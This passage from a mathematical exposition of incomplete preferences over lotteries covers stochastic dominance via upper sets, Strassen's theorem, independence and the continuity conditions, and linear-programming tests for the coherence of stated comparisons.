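If the order on outcomes is complete, every upper set of a finite list has the form "z or better". Then p passes the test against q if, for every z in the list, p gives at least as high a chance as q of z or better. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance and apply it mostly to sums of money. The upper-set test extends it to incomplete orders.

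A shorter test is to check only the sets "at least as good as z", one for each outcome z. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, show that a dominant lottery always passes this test, and that passing it is enough for dominance when the order is complete. Passing is also enough for the five jobs, because every compatible function there is a constant plus a non-negative combination of the indicators of four such sets.

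The shorter test is too lenient in general, as shown by a counterexample that Lederman credits to Jeffrey Sanford Russell. A version using the jobs adds a job D that is better than both A and B. Let p give D with probability 70% and W with probability 30%, and let q give A, B and D with probability one third each. The chance of a job at least as good as A is 70% under p and about 67% under q, and the same is true for B. The chance of D is 70% under p and 33% under q. So p passes the shorter test, even though it has a 30% risk of the worst job and q has no such risk. The difference shows up in the upper set that contains every job except W, which has probability 70% under p and 100% under q. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding W will prefer q.

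### Moving probability upwards

An equivalent test uses no utility functions. Lottery p dominates lottery q exactly when we can turn q into p by moving probability only to outcomes at least as good as the ones it came from. In the first example, we move the 50% on A to A+ and the 20% on W to B, and leave the 30% on B where it is.

Such a move never lowers the probability of an upper set, which proves one direction. If p dominates q but q does not dominate p, at least one move must lead to a strictly better outcome, so p has a strictly higher expected utility under every order-preserving function. If each dominates the other, all the moves are between equally good outcomes and the expected utilities are equal.

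The other direction, that the moves exist whenever p passes the upper-set test, is known as Strassen's theorem. According to *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019), Volker Strassen's 1965 paper mentions the result only briefly, as a possible application of another theorem, and the explicit statement comes from Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*. The theorem also covers infinite sets of outcomes if the order is closed and the outcomes form a Polish space (in essence, a complete metric space with a countable dense subset). Most statements of the theorem assume that no two different outcomes tie. Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, notes that the proof doesn't need this assumption, so the theorem holds for any quasipreference that meets the other conditions.

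### Finding the moves with a flow algorithm

Checking every upper set soon becomes impractical, and looking for the moves is much faster. If n outcomes are all incomparable, every subset is an upper set, so there are 2ⁿ of them, or more than a billion for thirty outcomes.

We can model turning q into p as a flow through a network of pipes. A source feeds each outcome x on the left through a pipe of capacity q(x). Pipes of unlimited capacity lead from x to every outcome on the right that is at least as good as x, and each outcome y on the right drains into a sink through a pipe of capacity p(y). We can turn q into p exactly when the network can carry a total flow of 1.

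Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, uses a smaller network, in which only outcomes more likely under q send probability and only outcomes more likely under p receive it. The smaller network has a solution whenever the larger one does, because if a solution moves some probability from x to y and some from y to z, we can send it straight from x to z and leave the probability on y alone. Sauro's pipes lead only to strictly better outcomes, so equally good outcomes should be merged first. In the example, A must send 50% and W 20%, while A+ must receive 50% and B 20%.

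Choosing the moves one at a time can lead to a dead end. If we first send W's 20% to A+, then A+ has room for only 30% of the 50% on A, and the remaining 20% cannot go to B, which is incomparable with A. A flow algorithm redirects W's 20% to B, which makes room in A+ for the rest of A's 50%. It continues until no rerouting increases the flow. Sauro gives a running time on the order of the cube of the number of outcomes.

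If p does not dominate q, the algorithm also finds an upper set that proves it. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink, and by the Ford–Fulkerson theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut. Consider any cut in the full network that avoids the unlimited pipes, and let S be the set of outcomes on the left that it leaves connected to the source. The cut must include the drain of every outcome at least as good as some member of S. These outcomes form an upper set U that contains S, so the capacity of the cut is at least 1 − q(S) + p(U).

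If p passes the upper-set test, then p(U) ≥ q(U) ≥ q(S), so every cut has capacity at least 1 and the full flow is possible. This proves Strassen's theorem for finitely many outcomes. If the largest flow is below 1, the minimum cut has p(U) < q(S) ≤ q(U), so p fails the test on the upper set U. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, trace the connection between the two theorems to a 1978 paper by Hansel and Troallic.

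### Half A+ and half B against C

The order on the five jobs does not settle whether a gamble with equal chances of A+ and B is better than C for sure. The upper set {C} has probability 0 under the gamble and 1 under C, while the upper set {A+, B} has probability 1 under the gamble and 0 under C, so neither option dominates the other. Moving probability from C only to outcomes at least as good cannot produce the gamble, because neither A+ nor B is at least as good as C.

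Two order-preserving utility functions confirm this. Both assign 0 to W, 1 to A, 2 to A+ and 1 to B, so the gamble's expected utility is 1.5. The order requires only that C be above W, so one function can assign 3 to C, which makes C better than the gamble, and the other can assign 0.5, which makes C worse. Each of the person's original scores gives the gamble an average of 70 and C only 62. Ranking lotteries by expected scores therefore puts the gamble above C, even though she prefers neither prize to C and her ranking of the jobs does not commit her to preferring the gamble.

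### Conclusions that need no numbers

When one lottery dominates another, we can compare them without assigning numbers to the outcomes. Cailloux and Destercke consider this one of the advantages of ordinary stochastic dominance, which needs only a complete ranking of the outcomes. Defining dominance with upper sets extends it to incomplete rankings.

In Sauro's example, a customer is renting computing power. She prefers lower prices and, at any given price, would rather have more memory than more storage. One offer has 8 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage, at 20, 40 or 60 cents an hour with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Another has 16 GB of memory and 250 GB of storage, at 20 cents with probability 1/3 and 40 cents with probability 2/3. She has not compared the first offer at 20 cents with the second at 40. The second offer still dominates, so software acting for her can discard the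 first without asking her further questions.

Dominance can also rank gambles whose prizes are incomparable. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discusses a puzzle by Caspar Hare to which Ralf Bader had applied dominance. In a version with jobs, a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains an offer of job A and which an offer of job B. Someone then improves the offer in the left envelope, turning A into A+ or B into B+. Suppose each improved job is better than the original, but neither version of A is comparable with either version of B. However the coin landed, the job in the left envelope is now incomparable with the one in the right. But as a lottery, the left envelope gives equal chances of A+ and B+, while the right gives equal chances of A and B, so the left dominates. This verdict assumes that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, and not which outcomes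 occur together.

The appeal of dominance does not depend on expected utility. Sauro considers every reflexive and transitive preference over lotteries that respects a given ranking of finitely many outcomes and satisfies a weak form of continuity and a substitution principle. The substitution principle requires that replacing part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better. If no two outcomes tie, the rankings that all these preferences share are exactly the dominance rankings, and adding the independence axiom adds no further shared rankings. Lederman rejects independence for incomplete preferences but keeps stochastic dominance as an axiom.

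### Why so few lotteries are ranked, and what adds rankings

Dominance is hard to satisfy, because a lottery fails to dominate another if it gives even one upper set a lower probability. A lottery dominates a sure outcome only if all its prizes are at least as good as that outcome. So L does not dominate A, however small its chance of W. Nor does A dominate L, because only L offers a chance of A+. If all the outcomes are incomparable, no lottery dominates a different one, because raising the probability of one outcome must lower the probability of another.

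As a rough measure, suppose we draw two lotteries over the five jobs at random, with every combination of probabilities equally likely. The chance that one dominates the other is 2/35, or about 6%. If the jobs were completely ranked, it would be 40%. Müller and Wiesel call exact dominance "often too demanding" even for quantities with a natural order. For instance, if two lotteries over lists of several quantities both follow multivariate normal distributions, one can dominate the other only if their covariance matrices are the same.

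Further judgments rule out some of the utility functions, so fewer have to agree. The most direct kind is another comparison between outcomes. If the person decides that A+ and B are both better than C, a lottery with equal chances of A+ and B dominates C. Deciding only that B is better than C would not be enough, because the lottery also gives a one-half chance of A+, which the person has not ranked against C.

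She could also compare the sizes of improvements. The gamble's expected utility is at least as high as C's exactly when u(A+) − u(C) ≥ u(C) − u(B), so she might judge that exchanging C for A+ would gain her at least as much as exchanging C for B would lose. She could also compare the two lotteries directly, or compare other lotteries that bear on them.

For money and other quantities, we can limit how much the value of an extra unit varies. Müller and Wiesel study utility functions whose slope in each quantity always lies between γ and 1. With γ = 0 this gives ordinary stochastic dominance, and with γ = 1 it ranks lotteries by the expected total of the quantities. Suppose the choice is between $100 for sure and a gamble that pays $200 with probability 99% and nothing otherwise. The gamble does not dominate, because it may pay less than $100. The utility function least favourable to the gamble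 has a slope of 1 below $100 and γ above, and even that function ranks the gamble at least as high as the $100 if 99γ ≥ 1. The gamble is therefore at least as good if no dollar is worth more than 99 times as much as any other.

These rankings are always transitive because they require every function in a class to agree. Some other relaxations of dominance rank one lottery above another whenever the first comes close enough, by some measure, to dominating the second, and Müller and Wiesel show that these rankings can be intransitive.

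The probability-moving test may no longer work once we add judgments. A more general form of the test turns the better lottery into the worse one by replacing each prize with an equally good or worse prize or lottery. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, prove that this is possible for every ranked pair exactly when the class of utility functions is closed under pointwise minimum. This means that for any two functions in the class, the class also contains the function that takes the lower of their values at each outcome. The class of all functions that never fall as outcomes improve is closed in this way, but the class built from u1 and u2 by taking non-negative combinations and adding constants is not. Every function in this second class ranks the gamble of half A+ and half B at least as high as C, but turning the gamble into C would require replacing both A+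 and B with C, which is incomparable with each of them.

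## What independence and continuity require

An order on outcomes ranks few lotteries, so the quasipreference ≿ will now rank lotteries directly. Under independence, each comparison between two lotteries determines many others, and a continuity condition determines the borderline cases. Two common versions of continuity rule out incompleteness if both are assumed.

### How far one comparison reaches

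Independence requires that, for all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.

The usual argument for independence is that the person gets r with chance 1 − α whichever option she takes, so only what she gets otherwise can matter. This argument depends on the mixture being a matter of chance. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences over blends of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy independence.

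Some authors assume only that adding a common chance of r preserves a ranking, not that removing it does. This weaker assumption allows some preferences that the "if and only if" rules out. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize to any smaller chance of it, and is indifferent among all the smaller chances, including no chance. Adding a common chance never reverses any of his rankings, but removing one can change them. He is indifferent between a 50% chance of the prize and no chance. If we remove the half chance of nothing that these share, he must compare the certain prize with nothing, and he prefers the prize.

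Suppose a person has told us that x ≻ z and y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z, where x, y and z are outcomes. We write a lottery as its probabilities of x, y and z, in that order. Going from 0.4x + 0.6z to y changes the probabilities by (−0.4, 1, −0.6). Under independence, any change in the same direction is also an improvement. For example, if p = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), then p − q = (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3), which is half the earlier change, so p ≻ q even though she has never considered either lottery.

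To see why, let t be the lottery 0.4x + 0.6z. A two-thirds chance of p and a one-third chance of t gives the same probabilities as a two-thirds chance of q and a one-third chance of y. Since y ≻ t, both are better than a two-thirds chance of q and a one-third chance of t. Removing the one-third chance of t from both sides leaves p ≻ q. The same argument works for any positive multiple of a change, with different mixing weights.

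Improvements can also be added. If p ≿ q and s ≿ t, then ½p + ½s ≿ ½q + ½s ≿ ½q + ½t, and the total change is half the sum of p − q and s − t. So the differences p − q with p ≿ q, together with their positive multiples, form a convex cone, meaning a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. The cone determines the relation, because p ≿ q exactly when p − q lies in it.

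Stochastic dominance is a special case in which every direction in the cone moves probability from some outcomes to others that are at least as good. A direct comparison between lotteries, such as y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z, can widen the cone.

### Drawing the cone

The three changes in probability always add up to zero, so two of them are enough for a drawing. Let a be the change in the probability of x, plotted from left to right, and b the change in the probability of y, plotted upwards. The preference for x over z is an arrow pointing right, at (1, 0). The preference for y over 0.4x + 0.6z is an arrow pointing up and slightly left, at (−0.4, 1). The cone is the wedge between the two arrows, with an angle of about 112 degrees. A change lies in it exactly when

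b ≥ 0 and a + 0.4b ≥ 0.

The opposite wedge contains the changes for the worse. The two gaps between the wedges, each about 68 degrees wide, contain the changes she does not rank.

| Comparison | a | b | a + 0.4b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | better |
| y against 0.2x + 0.8z | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | better |
| y against 0.5x + 0.5z | −0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | incomparable |
| x against y | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | incomparable |
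| z against 0.5x + 0.5y | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | worse |

The inequality a + 0.4b ≥ 0 compares expected utilities under a function that assigns x, y and z the values 1, 0.4 and 0, and b ≥ 0 compares them under a function that assigns 0, 1 and 0. Together, these two functions reproduce the relation.

If her preferences were complete, the cone would contain each change or its reverse. Suppose she decides that y is exactly as good as 0.7x + 0.3z. Then both (−0.7, 1) and its reverse (0.7, −1) are in the cone, and the wedge widens into the half-plane a + 0.7b ≥ 0. A single function, with values 1, 0.7 and 0, represents her preferences. With more outcomes the half-plane becomes a half-space, which *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes in a setting that also includes subjective probabilities. An incomplete relation has a narrower cone, which takes more than one function to describe.

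Even with completeness, independence does not determine how much of its boundary the cone contains. Suppose she ranks lotteries by expected utility with the values 1, 0.7 and 0, and breaks ties in favour of the lottery with the higher probability of y. Her preferences are complete and satisfy independence, but the cone contains only one half of its boundary line, and no single function represents them. This is again the lexicographic order, now over lotteries, and continuity conditions are imposed to exclude it.

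### The versions of continuity

Several conditions go by the name of continuity, and they fall into two families. Three of them require strict preferences to survive small changes:

- The Archimedean condition, in essence the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then (1 − ε)p + εr ≻ q for some small enough chance ε.
- The strong Archimedean condition: if p ≻ q, then the same holds for every lottery r, including those incomparable with q.
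- Open strict preference: if p ≻ q, then every lottery close enough to p is also better than q, and p is also better than every lottery close enough to q.

The other two require rankings to survive in the limit:

- Mixture continuity: if εp + (1 − ε)q ≻ r for every positive ε up to 1, then q ≿ r.
- Closed weak preference: the lotteries at least as good as q form a closed set, and so do those that q is at least as good as.

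With finitely many outcomes and independence, the strong Archimedean condition is equivalent to open strict preference, and mixture continuity is equivalent to closed weak preference. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, uses these equivalences and calls the strong condition "Archimedean", a name that other authors may use for a different condition. In the drawing, closed weak preference means that the cone contains its edges, and open strict preference means that no strict improvement lies on an edge.

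The wedge contains both its edges, so it satisfies mixture continuity, but it fails even the ordinary Archimedean condition. Let p be an even chance of x or y, and let q be an even chance of z or y. Then p ≻ q, because x ≻ z, and q ≻ z, because y ≻ z. Mixing a 1% chance of z into p gives x and y with probability 49.5% each and z with probability 1%. Compared with q, this mixture replaces almost all the risk of z with a chance of x, but she no longer prefers it to q, because the probability of y is half a percentage point lower. The same happens however small the chance of z mixed into p. She has told us nothing that limits how much better y might be than x, so any reduction in the probability of y makes the mixture and q incomparable.

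Removing the edges reverses the result. Suppose she prefers one lottery to another only when b > 0 and a + 0.4b > 0, and leaves all other pairs of different lotteries unranked. Strict preference is now open, since a positive number stays positive under a small enough change. But mixture continuity fails, because a lottery that gives y with any positive probability and x otherwise is better than z, while x is not ranked against z.

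A third person ranks two lotteries only when they give y the same probability, and then prefers the one with the higher probability of x. Her cone is a single arrow pointing right. She satisfies mixture continuity and the ordinary Archimedean condition, which only concerns lotteries she already ranks. She fails the strong condition, because mixing any extra chance of y into the better of two ranked lotteries makes them incomparable. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2018) uses an example of this form to separate the conditions.

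When preferences are complete and satisfy independence, all these differences between continuity conditions disappear, so textbooks can treat continuity as one axiom. Completeness alone is not enough. According to *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018), a complete and transitive relation can be Archimedean and still violate mixture continuity without some further assumption, such as convexity.

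### Schmeidler's theorem

A set is connected if we cannot split it into two non-empty open parts. *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (Schmeidler, 1971) proves that, on a connected set, a quasipreference with closed weak preference, open strict preference and at least one strict preference must be complete. This theorem is behind the earlier limit on finite sets of order-preserving functions. It does not involve lotteries or independence.

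The proof finds sets that are both open and closed. Suppose s ≻ t. The set of options that are better than t or worse than s is open, because strict preference is open. It is also closed, because including ties adds nothing. An option tied with t is already in the set because it is worse than s, and one tied with s is in it because it is better than t. The set is not empty, so every option is better than t or worse than s.

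Suppose that v and w are incomparable. By the result just proved, v is better than t or worse than s. Suppose v is better than t; the other case is symmetric. The same result, applied to v ≻ t, implies that w is better than t or worse than v. Since v and w are incomparable, w is better than t.

Therefore t is worse than both v and w. The options worse than both form an open set, and including ties again adds nothing, because if an option were tied with v and no better than w, then w would be at least as good as v, and v and w would be comparable. So this set is also both open and closed. It contains t, so it must contain every option, including v. But v is not worse than itself, so no incomparable pair can exist.

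The theorem does not apply to a set that comes in separate pieces. Suppose someone is considering medicine and law, each with a range of possible salaries. Within each career she prefers more pay, and she never ranks a job in one against a job in the other. Her preferences meet both continuity conditions and are incomplete. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) credits Khan and Uyanık with a converse, that a space is connected if every such non-trivial preference on it is complete. (Very small sets are an exception, since any strict preference between two options is already complete.)

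The chance of getting a medical job instead of a legal one can vary continuously from 0 to 1, so the lotteries over any set of outcomes form a connected set. The theorem therefore applies to a preference over lotteries on the five jobs, even though it doesn't apply to the order on the jobs themselves.

### An exact price for every improvement

Dubra's version replaces the topological conditions with algebraic ones. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, suppose a quasipreference satisfies independence and contains at least one strict preference. If it satisfies any two of mixture continuity, the strong Archimedean condition and completeness, it satisfies the third. Dubra shows that, under independence, mixture continuity and the strong Archimedean condition imply Schmeidler's conditions, and then applies Schmeidler's theorem. McCarthy and Mikkola use a purely algebraic proof to remove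 the restriction to finitely many outcomes and to explain why gaps disappear.

Let c and d be two improvements, meaning changes in probability that are strictly for the better. By the Archimedean condition, d − kc is still an improvement when k is small, but it must leave the cone for some larger k. Otherwise d/k − c would also stay in the cone as k grows, and mixture continuity would put its limit, −c, in the cone. This is impossible because c is a strict improvement.

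So there is a largest k for which d − kc is in the cone, because mixture continuity ensures that the cone includes this endpoint. If d − kc were a strict improvement, the Archimedean condition would allow a slightly larger k. She must therefore be indifferent to this change, so d is worth exactly k times c.

This gives every improvement an exact value in units of c. The strong Archimedean condition extends these values to all other changes. For any change w, c + εw is an improvement when ε is small enough, so it has a value, and this determines the value of w, which may be positive, negative or zero. She can then rank any two lotteries by the value of the difference between them. The consumer with no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges lacks an exact value of this kind.

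With only the ordinary Archimedean condition, trade-offs are guaranteed between improvements, but not for every change. McCarthy and Mikkola show that the lotteries then fall into separate groups, and that two lotteries are comparable exactly when they are in the same group. For the person whose cone is a single arrow, each group contains all the lotteries that give y a particular probability.

This rules out most ordinary gaps in preference, because if two lotteries are incomparable, no lottery can be better than both or worse than both. Jobs A and B are incomparable, yet both are better than W, so no preference over lotteries that agrees with the original order on the five jobs can satisfy independence, mixture continuity and the ordinary Archimedean condition together.

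### Choosing which continuity to keep

Incomplete preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence cannot satisfy both kinds of continuity. Schmeidler wrote that topological conditions serve only to make mathematical tools usable, but may imply "a very restrictive condition" (quoted in Khan and Uyanık, 2018, *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*). Continuity is easy to assume without argument because, as Khan and Uyanık point out, no finite number of observations can refute it.

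An economist who drops the completeness axiom can therefore still end up assuming completeness by assuming continuity. Schmeidler avoided this in 1969, when he extended a theorem of Aumann's on market equilibrium to consumers with incomplete preferences. He assumed only that strict preference was open. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) explains that full continuity and transitivity would have made his consumers' preferences complete, and his result would have followed directly from Aumann's.

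McCarthy and Mikkola find the open and closed conditions about equally plausible in the abstract. Both conditions express the idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another. McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an impossibility result because applying this idea everywhere forces completeness. They suggest that the choice between the conditions might depend on what the preference relation represents, or on which mathematical results are more convenient.

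The closed condition has a clear advantage for an analyst with a finite list of answers, because it adds no comparisons beyond those that independence and transitivity already imply. The smallest cone that contains finitely many directions always contains its edges, so closing it changes nothing. The open condition always adds some comparisons. For example, an analyst who keeps y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z under the open condition must also rank y above a lottery with slightly more than a 40% chance of x, which the person has not said.

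The open condition has advantages for choice. In the closed wedge, the function with values 0, 1 and 0 is not order-preserving, because it ties x with z, so it is a poor guide to choice on its own. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) keeps strict preference open and obtains a set of Aumann utilities, but the relation is then closed only if it is complete or has no strict preferences.

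One way to have both is to stop defining strict preference from ≿. Galaabaatar and Karni take strict preference as the basic relation and define weak preference separately, so p ≿ q without q ≿ p no longer implies that p is strictly preferred to q. In the drawing, strict preference could then be the inside of the wedge, and weak preference the wedge with its edges. The drawback is that x would be at least as good as z, and z not at least as good as x, without x being strictly preferred to z.

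One could also take the theorem as an argument for completeness, as McCarthy and Mikkola mention, or against independence. It is a fairly weak argument for completeness. The two continuity conditions together imply that a person has an exact rate of exchange between two improvements, so someone who doubts that she has such a rate has the same reason to doubt that both conditions hold.

### No continuity, and infinitely many outcomes

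Without any continuity condition, independence still produces the cone, but real-valued utilities may not describe it. McCarthy and colleagues note that independence alone is equivalent to ranking lotteries by the expectation of a utility whose values are vectors instead of single numbers. This representation covers lexicographic preferences, including incomplete ones.

McCarthy and colleagues then ask when a set of real-valued functions is enough to represent preferences. They work with mixture spaces, sets where we can mix any two members in any proportion, by rules that generalise averaging. Lotteries are the main example, and acts whose results depend on uncertain events are another. Mixture continuity is always necessary for an expected multi-utility representation. It is also sufficient if there are finitely many outcomes, or if the space has countable dimension, as when each lottery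 has finitely many prizes drawn from a countable list.

In every mixture space of uncountable dimension, however, some relation satisfies independence and mixture continuity but has no such representation. The construction adapts an example by Victor Klee. It uses one direction b₀ and uncountably many other independent directions. For every finite group of n of the others, b₀ plus 1/n times the group's average is a generator of the cone. The cone does not contain b₀, because every non-zero member includes a positive amount of some other direction. It does contain the endpoint of every line segment that otherwise lies inside it, so mixture continuity holds.

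But any linear function that is non-negative on the whole cone must also be non-negative at b₀. Since there are uncountably many other directions, infinitely many of them have values below some fixed number N. For a group of n of these, the added term is worth less than N/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If b₀ had a negative value, a large enough group would give some member of the cone a negative value too. So every compatible utility function assigns b₀ a non-negative value, although the relation does not rank b₀ as at least neutral, and no set of these functions can represent the relation. With only countably many directions, the function's values could grow fast enough along a list of them to let b₀ have a negative value.

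To restore the representation, McCarthy and colleagues add a condition they call countable domination. One ranked pair of lotteries covers another if the difference in value within the second is at most some finite multiple of the difference within the first. The Archimedean condition requires every strictly ranked pair to cover every other. Countable domination requires only that every ranked pair be covered by at least one member of a countable list of ranked pairs. The wedge violates the Archimedean condition but meets countable domination with a single pair, ½x + ½y against z.

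Strengthening mixture continuity is less successful. McCarthy and colleagues use the weak topology, which has the fewest open sets needed to make every real-valued function that respects mixing continuous. Closed weak preference, which concerns comparisons with one fixed lottery at a time, is then necessary but not sufficient. Closedness in the earlier sense, where both lotteries may vary, is stronger and also necessary, but they leave open whether it is sufficient on every mixture space.

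## Finding one expected-utility function that agrees with the stated comparisons

Someone with incomplete preferences over lotteries still ranks some of them, and an analyst can look for one utility function whose expectations agree with all of her rankings. If she gives a finite list of rankings, a computer can either find such a function or show exactly how the rankings contradict one another. A whole preference relation contains infinitely many comparisons, and such a function is then guaranteed to exist only under further conditions.

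### Coherent and incoherent answers

Suppose she has made m strict comparisons between lotteries, p₁ ≻ q₁, …, p_m ≻ q_m. The list is coherent if some function u on outcomes satisfies E_{p_i}[u] > E_{q_i}[u] for every i.

Let d_i(o) = p_i(o) − q_i(o) be the change in the probability of outcome o when we replace the rejected lottery q_i with the preferred lottery p_i. The requirement is then

Σ d_i(o) u(o) > 0 for every i,

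with the sum running over the outcomes. The lotteries fix the numbers d_i(o), and only the utilities are unknown, so each comparison is a linear inequality.

With three outcomes, we can solve the inequalities by hand. Suppose she says that x ≻ z, y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z, and 0.7x + 0.3z ≻ y. Since she prefers x to z, we can set u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0. Her other two answers then require 0.4 < u(y) < 0.7. Any value in this range agrees with all three answers, so the list is coherent.

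Suppose she says instead that x ≻ z, y ≻ 0.6x + 0.4z, and 0.5x + 0.5z ≻ y. No utility function fits these answers, because u(y) would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.5. Tracing arrows finds every contradiction in a ranking of outcomes, but it misses this one. One arrow leads from x to z, and two others lead from 0.5x + 0.5z to y and on to 0.6x + 0.4z, so there is no circle. To complete a circle, we need the arrow from 0.6x + 0.4z to 0.5x + 0.5z, which follows from x ≻ z by independence.

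### The search as a linear programme

A linear programme maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves programmes with many thousands of unknowns. Such software generally handles "at least" but not "strictly more than", so we add a margin t and make it as large as possible:

maximise t,
subject to Σ d_i(o) u(o) ≥ t for every comparison i,
and 0 ≤ u(o) ≤ 1 for every outcome o.

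A constant u always allows t = 0, so the maximum t is never negative. The answers are coherent exactly when the maximum is positive. The bounds on u don't rule out any preferences, because we can shift and rescale any utility function to fit between 0 and 1. Without the bounds, doubling u would double t, so t would have no maximum when the answers are coherent.

For the coherent list, the best margin is 0.15, with u(x) = 1, u(y) = 0.55 and u(z) = 0. For the incoherent list, the best margin is 0. To find the range of u(y), we can fix u(x) and u(z), drop the margin, and minimise and then maximise u(y). This gives limits of 0.4 and 0.7, and u(y) must lie strictly between them because the comparisons are strict.

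An answer of "at least as good" can also be written as an inequality, with 0 in place of t, and an answer of "equally good" as an equation.

### Why every failure comes with a proof

When no utility function fits, a theorem about linear inequalities guarantees a short proof of the contradiction. The theorem is Farkas's lemma, after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. In the version for strict inequalities, exactly one of the following is true:

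- Some u satisfies Σ d_i(o) u(o) > 0 for every comparison i.
- There are weights λ_i, none negative and at least one positive, such that Σ λ_i d_i(o) = 0 for every outcome o, with this sum running over the comparisons.

The weights are a proof that the comparisons are incoherent, and anyone can check it by addition without trusting the software that found them. For the incoherent list, the weights are 1, 1 and 0.1, and the table shows each change in probability multiplied by its weight.

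| Comparison | Weight | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≻ 0.6x + 0.4z | 1 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.5x + 0.5z ≻ y | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| x ≻ z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If some u fitted all three answers, each row would have a positive value under u, and so would their total. But the rows add up to no change, so their total has value 0, and no u can fit all three answers.

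We can also read the certificate as a pair of lotteries. Dividing the weights by their sum gives 10/21, 10/21 and 1/21. Suppose we pick one of the three comparisons with these probabilities and give her the side she prefers. She then gets x with probability 6/21, y with 10/21 and z with 5/21. If we give her the rejected side instead, the probabilities are the same, so by independence and transitivity she would have to prefer this lottery to itself.

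This argument does not use completeness, so a certificate rules out every quasipreference that satisfies independence. If there is no certificate, some u fits all the answers, and ranking lotteries by the expectation of u gives a complete preference that satisfies independence. Any finite list of strict comparisons that is compatible with independence and transitivity is therefore also compatible with completeness, so such a list can never show that someone's preferences are incomplete.

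We still have to show that a utility function exists whenever there is no certificate. Each d_i is a point in a space with one coordinate for each outcome, and a certificate exists exactly when some weighted average of these points is zero. If none is, let u be the weighted average closest to zero, with its coordinates as the utilities. Then, for every i, Σ d_i(o) u(o) is at least the squared distance from u to zero, which is positive. If the sum were smaller for some d_i, a small step from u towards d_i would give an average closer to zero. For the coherent list, the closest average is roughly (0.145, 0.010, −0.154). Shifting and rescaling it so that u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0 gives u(y) = 0.55 again.

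### Reading the weights

A linear-programming solver computes the weights along with the utilities, because the weights solve a second programme, called the dual. When the answers are coherent, the dual also measures how far they are from a contradiction. Any weights that add up to 1 give one mixture of the preferred lotteries and a corresponding mixture of the rejected ones. The largest margin t is the smallest amount of probability, over all choices of weights, that must be moved between outcomes to turn one mixture into the other. For example, if y ≻ 0.4x + 0.6z and 0.7x + 0.3z ≻ y each get weight one half, the mixtures differ only in where they put 0.15 of the probability, which matches the margin of 0.15. The preferred mixture puts it on x, and the rejected mixture puts it on z.

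Any incoherent list of strict comparisons contains a contradictory subset with no more comparisons than there are outcomes. With three outcomes, an incoherent list of a thousand answers must contain three or fewer that contradict one another. In the incoherent list above, the contradiction depends on all three answers. Without x ≻ z, for example, the other two fit a person who prefers z to x, with u(z) = 1, u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 0.45.

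If the list includes weak comparisons, a certificate must give positive weight to at least one strict comparison. A comparison between equally good lotteries may have a negative weight, since we can use it in either direction. When every comparison is between sure outcomes, the certificate amounts to one or more circles of arrows, so the earlier test is a special case of this one.

We can't tell from the weights which answer is mistaken, just as we can't tell from a circle of arrows, and there may be no mistake. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These two answers cancel when given equal weights. Someone who stands by both after seeing this is rejecting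 independence, and no expected-utility function will describe their preferences.

### Aumann's theorem for a whole relation

An infinite list of comparisons may not fit any expected-utility function, even if every finite part of the list is coherent. Suppose someone prefers C to W, but prefers a gamble between E and W to C, however small the chance of E. If u(W) = 0, the first preference requires u(C) > 0, but the others require u(C) < u(E)/n for every positive whole number n, which is impossible if u(C) is positive. Any finite number of these comparisons is coherent, because a large enough u(E) satisfies them.

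Aumann's continuity condition excludes such cases. For any lotteries p, q and r, if εp + (1 − ε)q ≻ r for every positive ε up to 1, then r is not strictly better than q. In the example, every mixture of E and W with a positive probability of E is better than C, so under this condition C cannot be better than W.

Aumann's condition is weaker than mixture continuity, which he thought too strong for his purposes, according to McCarthy and colleagues. Mixture continuity would require q to be at least as good as r, while Aumann's condition also allows the two to be incomparable. His condition therefore holds for both the closed wedge of improvements from the previous section and the open one, so an analyst who uses it need not choose between the two kinds of continuity.

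Aumann's theorem states that, with finitely many outcomes, every quasipreference over lotteries that satisfies independence and this condition has an Aumann utility. The proof uses separating hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries with a convex set on one side and a given point on the other.

Assume there is at least one strict preference, since otherwise a constant function works. Let K be the cone of strict improvements together with all its limits. With finitely many outcomes, every member of K is the endpoint of a line segment whose other points are all strict improvements. By Aumann's condition, such an endpoint is never a change for the worse, so if c is a strict improvement, the opposite change −c is not in K.

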